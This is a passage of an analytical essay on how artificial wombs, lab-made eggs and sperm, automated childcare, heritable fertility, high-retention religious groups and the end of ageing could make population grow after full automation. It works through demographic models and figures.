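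Partial ectogenesis would hardly change the number of people claiming resources, even if it worked perfectly. De Bie and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 13.4 million premature births a year, 4.2 percent of them before 28 weeks. That is about 560,000 babies out of roughly 130 million births, and many of them already survive. Saving all of them would increase the number of surviving babies each year by less than half a percent. The device would also do little to spare healthy women the burden of pregnancy, because skipping the second half would require surgery at 22 weeks.

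### The missing middle of pregnancy

Other researchers are working forwards from fertilization. They stop early with human embryos, mostly for legal and ethical reasons. *Human Blastoid* describes the "14-day rule", which forbids growing a human embryo for more than 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's layout. In *Human embryo research*, De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues propose a route to a 28-day limit.

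Work on animals has gone further. In 2019, two teams grew monkey embryos for 20 days, according to *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*. Researchers have since grown monkey embryo models, built from stem cells without egg or sperm, to day 25. *Cynomolgus Monkey (Macaca fascicularis) Embryo Models* notes that these models lost many of the cells that would normally form the placenta.

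Mouse pregnancy lasts only 20 days, and *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* reports that a team supported mouse embryos outside the womb from day 5 to day 11. The same device later kept embryos made entirely from stem cells alive for eight days, according to The Scientist's *Mouse Embryo*. Scientists working on similar embryos told Fortune (2022) that they expected the embryos to fail at about day 11 without a placenta. In October 2026, Ding Sheng's team at Tsinghua University announced mouse embryo models with blood vessels and rhythmically beating heart tissue. The team started from stem cells that it had chemically returned to a state like that of a newly fertilized egg, according to 吴 (2026) in *中国团队Nature发文*. Fewer of the models kept developing as time went on, and none has become a complete animal.

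Doctors count pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilization, so an embryo at the 14-day limit is in its fourth week. Artificial placentas are meant for babies of about 22 weeks. The 18 weeks in between are almost half the time from fertilization to birth, and nobody has kept any mammal developing outside the womb through the whole of the equivalent period. During those weeks the organs form and the fetus grows to about half a kilogram. For most of that time its umbilical vessels are too small for tubes, so it would need a living placenta or something that works like one.

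Some parts of an artificial womb exist in simple form. Researchers at Stanford have grown a three-dimensional womb lining and watched human embryos attach to it, according to TechNews' *史丹佛科學家打造體外子宮，助攻不孕醫學研究* (2026). Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A New View of Pregnancy's Earliest Moments* (2026) describes a stem-cell model of the first stages of the human placenta. Both teams want to understand why pregnancies fail, and neither is trying to grow a baby. A fully automated economy could do this research much faster than people do now, so the present pace is a poor guide to when complete ectogenesis might arrive.

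### Eggs and sperm from other cells

Progress on conception has been quicker. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, which later had pups of their own. The company Conception reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it turned human blood cells into stem cells and grew them into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. It has not yet brought the eggs to maturity. If it succeeds, it expects to be able to make "as many healthy eggs as a family needs" from a single blood sample.

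Research on sperm is at a similar stage. A University of Pennsylvania team made early-stage human sperm cells from skin or blood cells, according to Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). They combined human stem cells with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the result into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that some of the human or monkey cells began the division that produces sperm, but none matured fully.

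Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, describes another method, which has already produced human eggs that sperm can fertilize. Scientists put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg, using the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep. Each new egg uses up a donated one, so this method would let more people have genetically related children without increasing the supply of eggs.

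Vazquez also notes that more than a tenth of births in Spain already follow fertility treatment. People evidently accept technical help with conception when they need it. Cheap eggs would mainly remove the age limit on motherhood, which matters because many people now postpone having children. Someone would still have to carry each child until complete ectogenesis works.

### Which care parents would hand over

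Full automation would cover the work of nannies, nursery staff and teachers. Today's machines do much less. Parents can buy cots that rock a crying baby, monitors that track its breathing, AI tutors and talking toys. In November 2025 FoloToy suspended sales of one such toy, an AI teddy bear, after the consumer group PIRG found that the bear would discuss sex and explain where to find knives.

Experts have expected childcare to be harder to automate than housework. In 2023, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues published forecasts from 65 AI specialists in Britain and Japan. On average, the specialists thought machines could, within ten years, take over 44 percent of the time people spend on housework but only 28 percent of the time they spend on care. AI has improved a lot since then, so the figure for care may be too low.

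If machines took over 28 percent of the care, parents could raise 1.39 times as many children in the same number of hours (1 / 0.72), enough to lift fertility from 1.6 to 2.2 births per woman. But they might instead spend the saved time on the children they already had. Jonathan Guryan, Erik Hurst and Melissa Kearney found in 2008 that American mothers with a college degree spent about 4.5 hours a week more on childcare than mothers who had not gone beyond high school, even though they could usually afford more help. They also spent less time on housework, so parents with money seem to cut back on housework before childcare.

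Many parents would probably leave nappies, night feeds and school runs to robots, and keep meals, play, bedtime stories and comforting an upset child for themselves. If they want to give each child an hour of undivided attention a day, three or four children will fill their evenings, however good the robots are. This limits family size for anyone who wants to be a parent in the usual sense.

### Having the children people want, and wanting more

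These technologies would first help people who have fewer children than they would like. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 about the ideal family size, the average answer was 2.7 children and 45 percent chose three or more, while the US fertility rate was about 1.6. This comparison overstates the gap, because Gallup asked about families in general, and people usually plan to have closer to two children themselves. Europeans tend to give an ideal slightly above two and have about 1.4.

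The reasons people give are mostly financial. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries by the UN Population Fund, 39 percent of respondents said lack of money had kept or would keep them from having as many children as they wanted, and only 12 percent named infertility. Money came up more often in South Korea (58 percent) than in Sweden (19 percent). The lottery studies are a reason to doubt these answers, although respondents may have been thinking of jobs, childcare and housing as well as money.

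Single people could gain the most, because automated care and artificial wombs would make it far easier to raise a child without a partner. This could add births among people who now have no children.

If everyone had as many children as they wanted, fertility in rich countries might rise to about 2.2 children per woman. The following table shows how long a ten-thousandfold reserve would last at that rate, and what would happen if people came to want more children. It again assumes 30 years between generations.

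| Children per woman | Population growth per year | Time to use up a ten-thousandfold reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.16% | 5,900 years |
| 2.7 | 0.84% | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 2.1% | 430 years |

Helping people have the children they already want would therefore threaten the endowment only slowly, and perhaps not at all if the number they want keeps falling. A rise in that number would matter far more, but surveys provide almost no evidence on whether it would happen. A woman who says she wants two children is taking into account two pregnancies and several years of broken sleep. No survey has covered people who grew up in a world where having children required neither. They might still want two because their friends have two, or they might want four because raising four would be easy.

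### A few people with a thousand children each

Averages also obscure the few people who want far more children than they could raise themselves. In 2018 a Bangkok court gave a Japanese businessman custody of 13 children whom surrogate mothers had carried for him. Today, anyone who wants hundreds of children must find women willing to bear them, and a woman who wants that many is also limited by her supply of eggs. With manufactured eggs, artificial wombs and robot carers, the main limit would be money. At LendingTree's figure, a thousand children would cost about $303 million, which a billionaire could pay now. The cost should be much lower after full automation, and a large enough stipend for every newborn would cover all of it.

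A very small number of such people could change the total. Suppose that in a country of a million adults, one in a thousand decides to have a thousand children, while the rest have 0.8 each, or 1.6 per couple. The 1,000 enthusiasts have a million children, and the other 999,000 adults have 799,200. The enthusiasts account for 56 percent of all births, and the next generation is 80 percent larger than the last. Without them, it would be 20 percent smaller.

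In general, if a fraction f of adults have K children each and everyone else has c, the enthusiasts' share of births is

fK / (fK + (1 − f)c)

With c at 0.8, the numbers come out as follows. Replacement here means 1.05 children per adult.

| Children per enthusiast | Enthusiasts needed for half of all births | Enthusiasts needed to reach replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 adult in 14 | 1 adult in 37 |
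| 100 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 40,000 |

An opinion poll of a thousand people would probably include no one from a group that makes up one in 12,500 people, so it is risky to predict births after full automation from what the average person wants. But these people would be easy to find, because they could not keep a household with a thousand infants secret for long. Most of the public would probably object on the children's behalf.

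A government would be harder to stop. It might want more soldiers, more voters or, if the world divided the endowment by head, more claimants. Under that division, a country of 10 million people in a world of 10 billion would hold 0.1 percent of all claims. If it produced an extra million children a year for 20 years, it would triple its share to 0.3 percent. It would need about 730,000 artificial wombs, each in use for 38 weeks at a time. Other countries would lose part of their share unless they did the same.

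Large families of this kind could use up the reserve even if children born into them were no more likely than anyone else to have large families themselves. If one adult in a thousand in every generation had a thousand children, the population would grow by about 2 percent a year and exhaust a ten-thousandfold reserve in about 470 years.

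## Whether large families come to dominate over generations

Ordinary differences in family size could also use up the endowment, if children tend to have families as large as their parents did. Suppose half the women in a population have one child each and the other half have three. The average is two, so the population roughly replaces itself, but three quarters of the next generation come from the larger families. If every daughter has exactly as many children as her mother did, the average rises to 2.5 in that generation and 2.8 in the one after.

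Real daughters match their mothers' family size much less closely. The resemblance comes partly from genes and partly from upbringing. Researchers disagree about how strong it is and whether other social changes will outweigh it.

### How heritable fertility is

*Heritability* is the fraction of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Collins and Page review estimates for fertility in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2019). Among Danish women, the heritability of the number of children was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Heritability plausibly rose because people became able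 to choose how many children to have, and genes influence how many they want. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) prefers a lower figure of about 0.15, based on a study of the gaps between births.

*What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* argues roughly that genes for high fecundity make little difference because modern couples stop well short of the number of children they are biologically able to have. This is a good reply to anyone who expects fertility to rebound through better sperm or later menopause. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that large families come to dominate, because an American study that Collins and Page cite found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for the number of children people want, consider ideal or expect.

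Heritability also depends on circumstances, and full automation would change them. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that genetic variants associated with more education are becoming slightly rarer. It proposes that this is because people with high earning power lose more pay when they look after children. If nobody worked for pay, that kind of selection should stop. Selection for wanting children might become stronger, since people who want them would face fewer obstacles to having them.

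### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

Here h² is heritability (the square is a historical convention), S is how far the parents exceed the population average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. If a farmer breeds only from cattle that are 10 litres above the herd's average for milk yield, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation will be 3 litres above that average.

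People with more children contribute more to the next generation, so selection for fertility happens without anyone choosing the parents. If women have f children on average, with variance V, the average child comes from a family of f + V/f children, so the selection differential S is V/f. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so S is always 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility then rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, whatever its starting level.

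They put this into the United Nations' projection method, which had assumed that each country's fertility would settle around a long-term average after falling. With 30-year generations, the world's total fertility rate still drops from 2.52 in 2010–15, but only to 2.21 by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption. World population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. The effect is largest where fertility fell earliest, as in Europe, where the rate ends the century at 2.46 instead of 1.83.

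An extra billion people would use very little of a ten-thousandfold reserve, but the equation lets fertility keep rising without limit. In a population that starts at 1.6 children per woman and gains 0.3 per generation, numbers fall for two generations and then grow ever faster, using up the reserve after about 500 years. Halving the heritability to 0.15 only extends this to about 700 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because selection tends to use up the genetic variation it works on, so heritability should decline, and because the 500-year case ends with women having more than six children each on average.

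### What births have done since

The forecast has done badly so far. The world's fertility rate is already about 2.2 or 2.3, roughly where Collins and Page expected it to be in 2100. An earlier paper by Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery, according to First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*. In the United States, the rate instead fell from slightly over 2 in 2007 to about 1.66, according to *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025).

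Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, a measure that isn't distorted by changes in when people have children. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered, and they expect low fertility to last.

This doesn't refute selection, which may be raising births while something stronger lowers them. At 0.3 children per generation, selection would add only 0.1 per decade, and the American rate fell at least twice as fast. Collins and Page warned that new lifestyles or technologies, such as AI, robotics and very attractive virtual reality, could delay the recovery.

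In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson is suspicious of the idea that selection is about to start working now, because it did not rescue the ancient Greek and Roman empires or prevent the declines of the last few centuries. The Danish twin data offer a partial answer. If the heritability of family size was near zero until people began to limit their families, selection would have had little effect before then. That explanation is becoming less convincing for countries where people have been limiting their families for a century.

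Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured the effect directly with surveys from 40 developing countries. He compared women's average fertility with what it would have been if their mothers had all had the same number of children. The calculation resembles the breeder's equation, but it replaces heritability with the link between mothers' and daughters' fertility, which can reflect culture as well as genes. In populations with fertility below 3, the overrepresentation of large families raised fertility by about 4 percent. At two children per woman, that is an increase of 0.08 children, about a quarter of what Collins and Page assume. If this increase accumulated over generations, a population at 1.6 children per woman would need about 200 years to return to 2.1, compared with 50 at their rate.

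Vogl also found that in the older cohorts of many countries, women with more siblings went on to have fewer children. Better-off parents had once had the largest families, and their educated daughters were among the first to have small ones. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social background, the link between parents' and children's family sizes was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other rich countries found that the link stayed stable or strengthened. An economy without jobs could change the pattern again, and the people with the most children today might not be the ones with the most afterwards.

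### When a high-fertility group still shrinks

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make a more basic objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They point out that the equation Collins and Page use has no term for how many children people want on average, so it implies that fertility in rich countries should always be rising. They also show that a population can shrink forever even if it contains a group with above-replacement fertility whose children usually take after their parents.

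Their model counts only women, of two types. High-fertility women have F_H daughters each and low-fertility women have F_L, where 1 is replacement. A daughter of a high-fertility mother becomes a high-fertility adult with probability p, and a daughter of a low-fertility mother stays low with probability q. If H and L are the numbers of each type now, the next generation has

H′ = p × F_H × H + (1 − q) × F_L × L

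L′ = (1 − p) × F_H × H + q × F_L × L

In the simplest case, daughters of low-fertility mothers always stay that way, so q is 1 and the high-fertility group gets no recruits. It then shrinks whenever

p × F_H < 1

If women in a group have 1.2 daughters each and 80 percent of those daughters stay, the group shrinks by 4 percent per generation. The daughters who leave have too few children to make up the loss, so the whole population eventually declines.

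Recruits make the threshold slightly easier to reach. In general the population declines if

p × F_H < [1 − F_H × F_L + F_L × (F_H − 1) × q] / (1 − F_L)

Arenberg and colleagues work through a case with F_H at 1.2, F_L at 0.33, p at 80 percent and q at 75 percent, so that a quarter of low-fertility mothers' daughters switch to large families. The left side is 0.96 and the right side about 0.975, so the population declines. If there are 1,000 women of each type at the start, the high-fertility women have 1,200 daughters and the low-fertility women have 330. About 1,040 of these daughters become high-fertility women (960 who stayed and 82 who switched), and about 490 become low-fertility women. The population eventually settles at about three quarters high-fertility and one quarter low-fertility, and then shrinks by 1.3 percent per generation. Anyone who surveyed these women would find that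 daughters from large families tended to have large families, and might wrongly conclude that the population was about to grow.

But the same population would grow if p were only slightly higher, at 82 percent instead of 80. The model proves that growth isn't guaranteed, but whether it happens depends on the real values of retention and fertility.

Arenberg and colleagues looked for evidence on those values in surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of its births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries between women born in the early 1950s and those born up to the late 1980s. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, divided by whether the women lived in the north or south, lived in a town or the countryside, were Muslim, and had any schooling. Religious American women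 still have more children than other American women, but family sizes fell by about 20 percent among both between women born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

This is strong evidence that large populations with high fertility don't keep it, but weaker evidence about small ones. A few hundred thousand people with seven children each would barely change any of those averages, and the argument for selection holds if even one such group lasts.

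### A supply of new reasons to have few children

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled what happens to such groups when culture keeps changing. Each person in their simulations inherits a preference for a large or small family but learns a way of life from the people around them. At the start, 80 percent would prefer a small family, yet fertility is high because nobody has a low-fertility lifestyle they could copy. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among those inclined to it, and births drop. Those who don't adopt it continue to have large families, and their descendants come to dominate the population over generations.

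Fertility can stay low in these simulations if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing and each attracts some of the people who resisted the last one. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, stresses that new lifestyles have to appear at a high rate. Arenberg and colleagues get permanent decline without any new lifestyles, because in their model a constant fraction of children leaves the high-fertility group in every generation.

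Several such changes lowered births over the last two centuries, including women's paid work, reliable contraception and higher incomes. Collins and Page suspect that lowering births further is getting harder, because any new change has to work on people whom the earlier ones did not affect. An automated economy could produce new entertainments and ways of living much faster than any earlier society, which is a reason to think low fertility could continue for a long time. But a community that rejects new lifestyles on principle would be hard to influence this way.

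### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are Christians, mostly in rural parts of the United States, who travel by horse and buggy and strictly limit their use of technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, there are 421,200 of them in North America, 32 percent more than in 2017. Very few outsiders convert, but families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as adults.

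The Amish pass Arenberg and colleagues' test. Five children per woman is about 2.4 times replacement. Multiplying that by the 85 percent of children who stay in the group gives 2.0, twice what the group needs to maintain its numbers. Stone and colleagues put fertility higher, at just over six. They identified probable Amish women in a national survey by language, farming and the absence of a telephone, and found closely matching results in 71 directories that Amish communities compile for themselves. Fertility has barely changed since women born in the 1950s were having children, although some of the less strict churches show signs of birth control.

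The Amish population has grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 2017. At that rate it would reach ten billion in about 320 years. Elizabethtown College gives a doubling time of about 20 years, at which it would take about 290 years. Growth over the latest year was only 2.5 percent, and at that rate it would take about 410 years.

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing faster. Israel has about 1.45 million, up from 750,000 in 2009 (Cahaner and Malach, 2025, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*). They make up 14.3 percent of the population and are projected to reach nearly a quarter by 2050 (projection reported in Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*).

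| | Amish in North America | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 (2026) | 1,452,350 (2025) |
| Children per woman | Just over 6 | 6.5 |
| Retention below which numbers would fall | 35% | 32% |
| Recent growth per year | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Time to reach ten billion at that rate | 320 years | 215 years |
| Time to use up a ten-thousandfold reserve | 610 years | 430 years |

The last row assumes that the reserve could support ten thousand times today's eight billion people and that each member claims an average portion. The Amish might want much less, since they live simply by choice, but a law that gave every person an equal portion would still set one aside for each of them.

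Other fast-growing religious groups have slowed down, which is a good reason to distrust these dates. In 1984 the sociologist Rodney Stark projected that the Latter-day Saints would grow by about 4 percent a year and become a major world religion. Stewart (2022) reports that active membership and the number of congregations grew by less than 1 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, as fertility, conversions and the retention of members' children all declined. The Hutterites, who live in isolated colonies in North America, once had about ten children per married woman. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* notes that they strictly observed their ban on birth control only until some time in the second half of the twentieth century.

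Haredi fertility has also fallen, from 7.5 in 2003–05 to 6.5 in 2021–23, and the Taub Center's *New demographic era sees population growth dip below 1%* (2026) reports declines in every sector of Israeli society. If the Haredi rate kept falling by one child every 18 years, it would reach replacement in about 80 years. By then there would be many more Haredim, but far fewer than ten billion. Hanson doubts that any culture stays the same for long enough. He argues that even if the Amish or Haredim replaced everyone else, their values would drift as other people's have.

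Still, the Amish have done better than most such examples. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* quotes a figure of about 5,000 Amish in 1920. Since then they have kept large families through the arrival of cars, television, the contraceptive pill and the internet, in a country where any adult member can leave. Departures may even have made the group more stable, if the people least suited to the life leave and raise their children elsewhere. The world also has many small religious groups. Even if most fail to sustain their growth, as the Latter-day Saints failed to match Stark's projection, the total population will eventually grow if one of them keeps succeeding.

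Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach this conclusion with a model in which parents put effort into passing on their own identity. They fitted it to American and world data and found that groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows. However, the American population eventually grows when they sort people by religion but shrinks when they sort them by race. The religious version assumes bigger differences between groups and uses the number of children that older women had over their lives, while the racial version uses the lower birth rates of 2023. The finding that high-fertility groups gain share is much more believable than the finding that total numbers rise.

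### Retention after full automation

A guaranteed income could make it easier to stay in an insular community or easier to leave. Some evidence for the first effect comes from Israel, where the state supports many Haredi men who study religious texts full time. Their number grew by 83 percent between 2013 and 2023, faster than the Haredi population. Cahaner and Malach think that increased state support was the likely cause, and that it also stopped the movement of Haredi men into paid work. Men with an income from elsewhere have less need to work alongside people who live differently. After full automation, every community could live without paid work.

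But the need for paid work also keeps some people from leaving Haredi communities. Only 16 percent of Haredi boys take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 86 percent of pupils in Israel's other Jewish schools, so a young man who leaves is badly prepared for most jobs. With a stipend of his own, he would not need a job. Much would depend on who receives the money. A payment to each adult makes leaving easier, while a payment to parents or to the community gives a teenager with doubts a reason to stay quiet.

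AI tutors are too new for anyone to have followed the children they teach into adulthood, but researchers have studied the effects of television. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found in 2012 that births fell in Brazilian communities after soap operas, which mostly showed small families, began to air there. If contact with the outside world lowers births, an AI that will discuss anything with a curious child could do more than television did. Yet internet use among the Haredim rose from 42 percent in 2015 to 69 percent, and Cahaner and Malach report no substantial change in fertility patterns over that decade. Most of the fall in Haredi fertility from 7.5 to 6.5 children per woman must therefore have come earlier. Outside contact could have a larger effect on whether children remain Haredi, since most of the recruits the army counts as Haredi no longer see themselves that way.

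Parents who control the tutor could get the opposite result. Insular communities now have to find enough teachers who share their beliefs, and they give up some useful education to keep outside ideas away. A tutor that taught medicine or engineering well, never contradicted the family's religion and reported a child's doubts to the parents would remove this trade-off. It could also screen everything the child read or watched.

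Parents might one day shape their children more deliberately, by choosing embryos partly for temperament or using AI to find out which experiences make a particular child adopt their values. This would act like higher heritability in the breeder's equation. If children inherited their parents' family size perfectly, each generation would add one child per woman instead of 0.3. Parents with small families could use the same methods to pass on their preferences, but they would have fewer children to pass them on to. If all parents succeeded completely, any group that stayed above replacement would end up supplying almost the whole population.

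Better retention would make the most difference to groups with moderately large families. The next table shows how long a community of one million people would take to reach ten billion, assuming 30-year generations and no converts.

| Children per woman | 50% stay | 70% stay | 85% stay | 100% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shrinks | No growth | 1,420 years | 770 years |
| 4 | Shrinks | 960 years | 570 years | 430 years |
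| 6 | 770 years | 400 years | 310 years | 260 years |

For a group like the Amish, raising retention from 85 to 100 percent would bring the date forward by only about 50 years. But a community with three children per family, which is common among religious people in rich countries, would go from a stable population to growth without limit if it raised retention from 70 to 85 percent. Many more people live in families like that than in Amish or Haredi ones. Their numbers have not grown rapidly, partly because so many of their children grow up to live like everyone else. Parents with better tools could change that without having more children.

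## Population growth when people stop ageing

All the calculations so far assume that people will keep dying at about the ages they do now. If ageing stopped, most of those deaths would not happen, and even a population with few births could grow.

The simplest case is a *stationary population*, in which births and deaths balance. Its size is

N = B × e

where B is the number of births a year and e is life expectancy. If the world's roughly 130 million births a year continued and life expectancy were 75, population would settle at 9.75 billion. If people lived to 150 instead, it would settle at 19.5 billion. The extra people would build up over about 75 years in which few died, and then deaths would catch up with births again. Doubling the lifespan therefore doubles the population once, which uses up one of the 13.3 doublings in a ten-thousandfold reserve.

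This assumes that births stay constant. In reality they depend on how many parents there are and how many children each of them has.

### If nobody dies

Suppose that nobody ever dies, that boys and girls are equally common, and that each person has r children on average. Every child has two parents, so r is half the total fertility rate. A starting population P has rP children, r²P grandchildren and so on, and all of them stay alive. If r is below 1, the total approaches

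P × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = P / (1 − r)

With a fertility rate of 1.0, each generation is half the size of the last, and the population never exceeds twice its starting size. With a rate of 1.6, the limit is five times the starting size. The true totals would be lower, because many people in the starting population have already had their children. At a rate of 2.0 there is no limit, but growth is slow because each generation adds the same number of people as the one before. Growth is exponential only at rates above 2.0.

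The next table compares this with present death rates, again assuming 30 years between generations.

| Children per woman | Ten-thousandfold reserve, present death rates | Ten-thousandfold reserve, no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Lasts, as population shrinks | Lasts, as population at most doubles |
| 1.6 | Lasts, as population shrinks | Lasts, as population grows at most fivefold |
| 2.0 | Lasts, as population slowly shrinks | 300,000 years |
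| 2.7 | 1,100 years | 790 years |
| 4 | 430 years | 370 years |

In the long run, a moderate rise in births increases population more than ending death entirely. IEET's *Longevity = Overpopulation* starts with 1,000 people whose women give birth at 20. If each woman has two children and nobody dies, the population reaches 26,000 after 500 years. If each has 2.5 children and everyone dies at 80, it reaches at least 780,000. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* argues more generally that living longer after having children only multiplies a population by a constant and does not change its exponential growth rate.

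Over a few decades, lower death rates can affect population size more than higher fertility, because preventing deaths among people already alive takes effect at once. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares the effect of death rates as low as Japan's with that of an immediate rise in fertility to replacement in each country. Bulgaria had 6.94 million people in 2021 and is on course for 5.45 million in 2050. It would have 5.88 million with replacement fertility but 6.29 million with Japanese death rates. In at least 28 countries and territories, lower death rates would do more than higher fertility to limit the decline by 2050.

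### Accidents and the replacement level

People who didn't age would still die in accidents, murders and epidemics. If the risk of death were one in a thousand a year at every age, life expectancy would be 1,000 years. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis, 2023) uses the same figure for a world in which medicine has halted ageing completely.

Accidents would hardly change the replacement level if people still had children at the usual ages. About 3 percent of people would die before 30, so each woman would need about 2.06 children to replace her generation. That is close to today's 2.1 because replacement depends on deaths before and during the childbearing years, and ageing mostly kills people later.

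Accidents do change the long-run total when fertility is low. With no deaths, a population with 1.6 children per woman levels off. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an accident each year, the population peaks at about 3.4 times its starting size after some 250 years. It then declines because too few children are born to replace the people who die, and it returns to its starting size after about 1,600 years in total.

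Davis concludes that a life expectancy of 120 would add little to population at the fertility rates of rich countries, while one of 1,000 could lead to severe overpopulation even at very low fertility. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but whether the overpopulation is severe depends on the resources available. A 3.4-fold rise would take the population from eight billion to about 27 billion. That might be disastrous with today's farms and power stations, but it would use up less than two doublings of a ten-thousandfold reserve.

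In an earlier projection, described in Davis's Orbiter essay *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour found that a billion people who lived to 150 and had 1.5 children per woman would triple in number in 125 years and then stay at three billion indefinitely. The tripling is about right, but the total would have to fall once the large early generations died, because each generation would be a quarter smaller than the last. Davis and Davoudpour have since revised their formula to include deaths from causes other than ageing.

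### Simulations of defeated ageing

The best-known simulations are by the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who published *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* in 2010. They started with the Swedish population of 2005, about nine million people, and projected it forward by 100 years. They followed each age group separately and kept births per woman at each age as they were in 2005. More summarizes the results:

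| Assumption | Change in Sweden's population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| People age as they do now | Falls by a third |
| A tenth of people stop ageing at 60 | Falls by 28% |
| A tenth stop at first, another 1% join each year, and 5% never do | Falls by 13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | Rises by 22% |
| Rejuvenation begins at 40, and the risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | Rises by 47% |

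The growth is small because Swedish women were having fewer than two children. *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* explains that such a population approaches an upper limit, as in the series above. Fertility has fallen since, and Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070* (2025) reports that the rate in 2024 was the lowest ever recorded. A new simulation using current birth rates would probably show less growth.

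However, "no ageing after 60" extends life less than it might seem to. The yearly risk of death stays at the level of a 60-year-old, so half of men still die by 134 and half of women by 180. That implies a risk of roughly 0.8 percent a year for men and 0.5 percent for women, several times what Davis assumes. The age at which ageing stops also makes a large difference. *There is No Overpopulation*, published by Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, reproduces an earlier summary by Gavrilov and Gavrilova in which nobody ages after 50. Sweden's population then rises from 9.1 to 13.3 million in 50 years. The summary gives this increase as 35 percent, but its own figures work out to 46 percent.

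Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues did a similar exercise for the whole world in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (2015). They assumed that new treatments would nearly eliminate death and illness from disease over 20 years, starting as early as 2020, and would also end infertility. Extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) give a central projection of 14.8 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing, compared with 10.1 billion if medicine improved at the usual pace. Depending on fertility, the total could range from 11.6 billion to 20 billion.

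Even 20 billion people would be only two and a half times today's population. In all the projections, ending ageing would not threaten a very large endowment within a century. The projections are much less informative about what happens afterwards, because that depends on whether people who live for centuries keep having children.

Nobody yet knows how to stop ageing. According to *The Geroscience Perspective on One Health*, it is uncertain whether drugs against ageing are safe and effective in humans, and how much healthy life they would add. Gavrilov and Gavrilova find that survival past 100 has not improved significantly in 80 years, and nobody has outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. In estimates that More cites, eliminating all cancer would add only about 3.5 years to American life expectancy, and eliminating cancer, diabetes and cardiovascular disease together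 would raise it only to about 90. Yet America's National Institutes of Health spend more than 99 percent of their research money on work on one disease at a time, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. As with artificial wombs, though, automated research could go much faster.

### A longer fertile life

Women now become infertile at around 50. Gavrilov and Gavrilova kept this limit, and in the series above, each person has a fixed number of children and then stops. A treatment that kept the whole body young might keep the ovaries young too. Even if it didn't, eggs made from other cells would remove the limit.

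The number of children per lifetime then becomes a poor guide to growth, because a lifetime could last a thousand years. What matters is how many children people have per century. If women have c children each per century, and men and women are equally numerous, births come to c/200 of the population each year. With a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand, the growth rate is approximately

c/200 − 1/1,000

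The population replaces itself when c is 0.2, or one child per woman every 500 years. With one child per woman per century, births are 0.5 percent of the population and deaths 0.1 percent, so numbers grow by about 0.4 percent a year and exhaust a ten-thousandfold reserve in about 2,300 years. With two per century, it takes about 1,000 years. (The formula treats children as if they could already be parents. Allowing for 20 years of childhood would slow growth by up to a fifth.)

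Even at one child per century, a woman who lived for 1,000 years would have ten children, five times as many as she needed to replace herself and her partner. This rate is an average, so the population would grow just as fast if nine women in ten never had children and the tenth had one every ten years.

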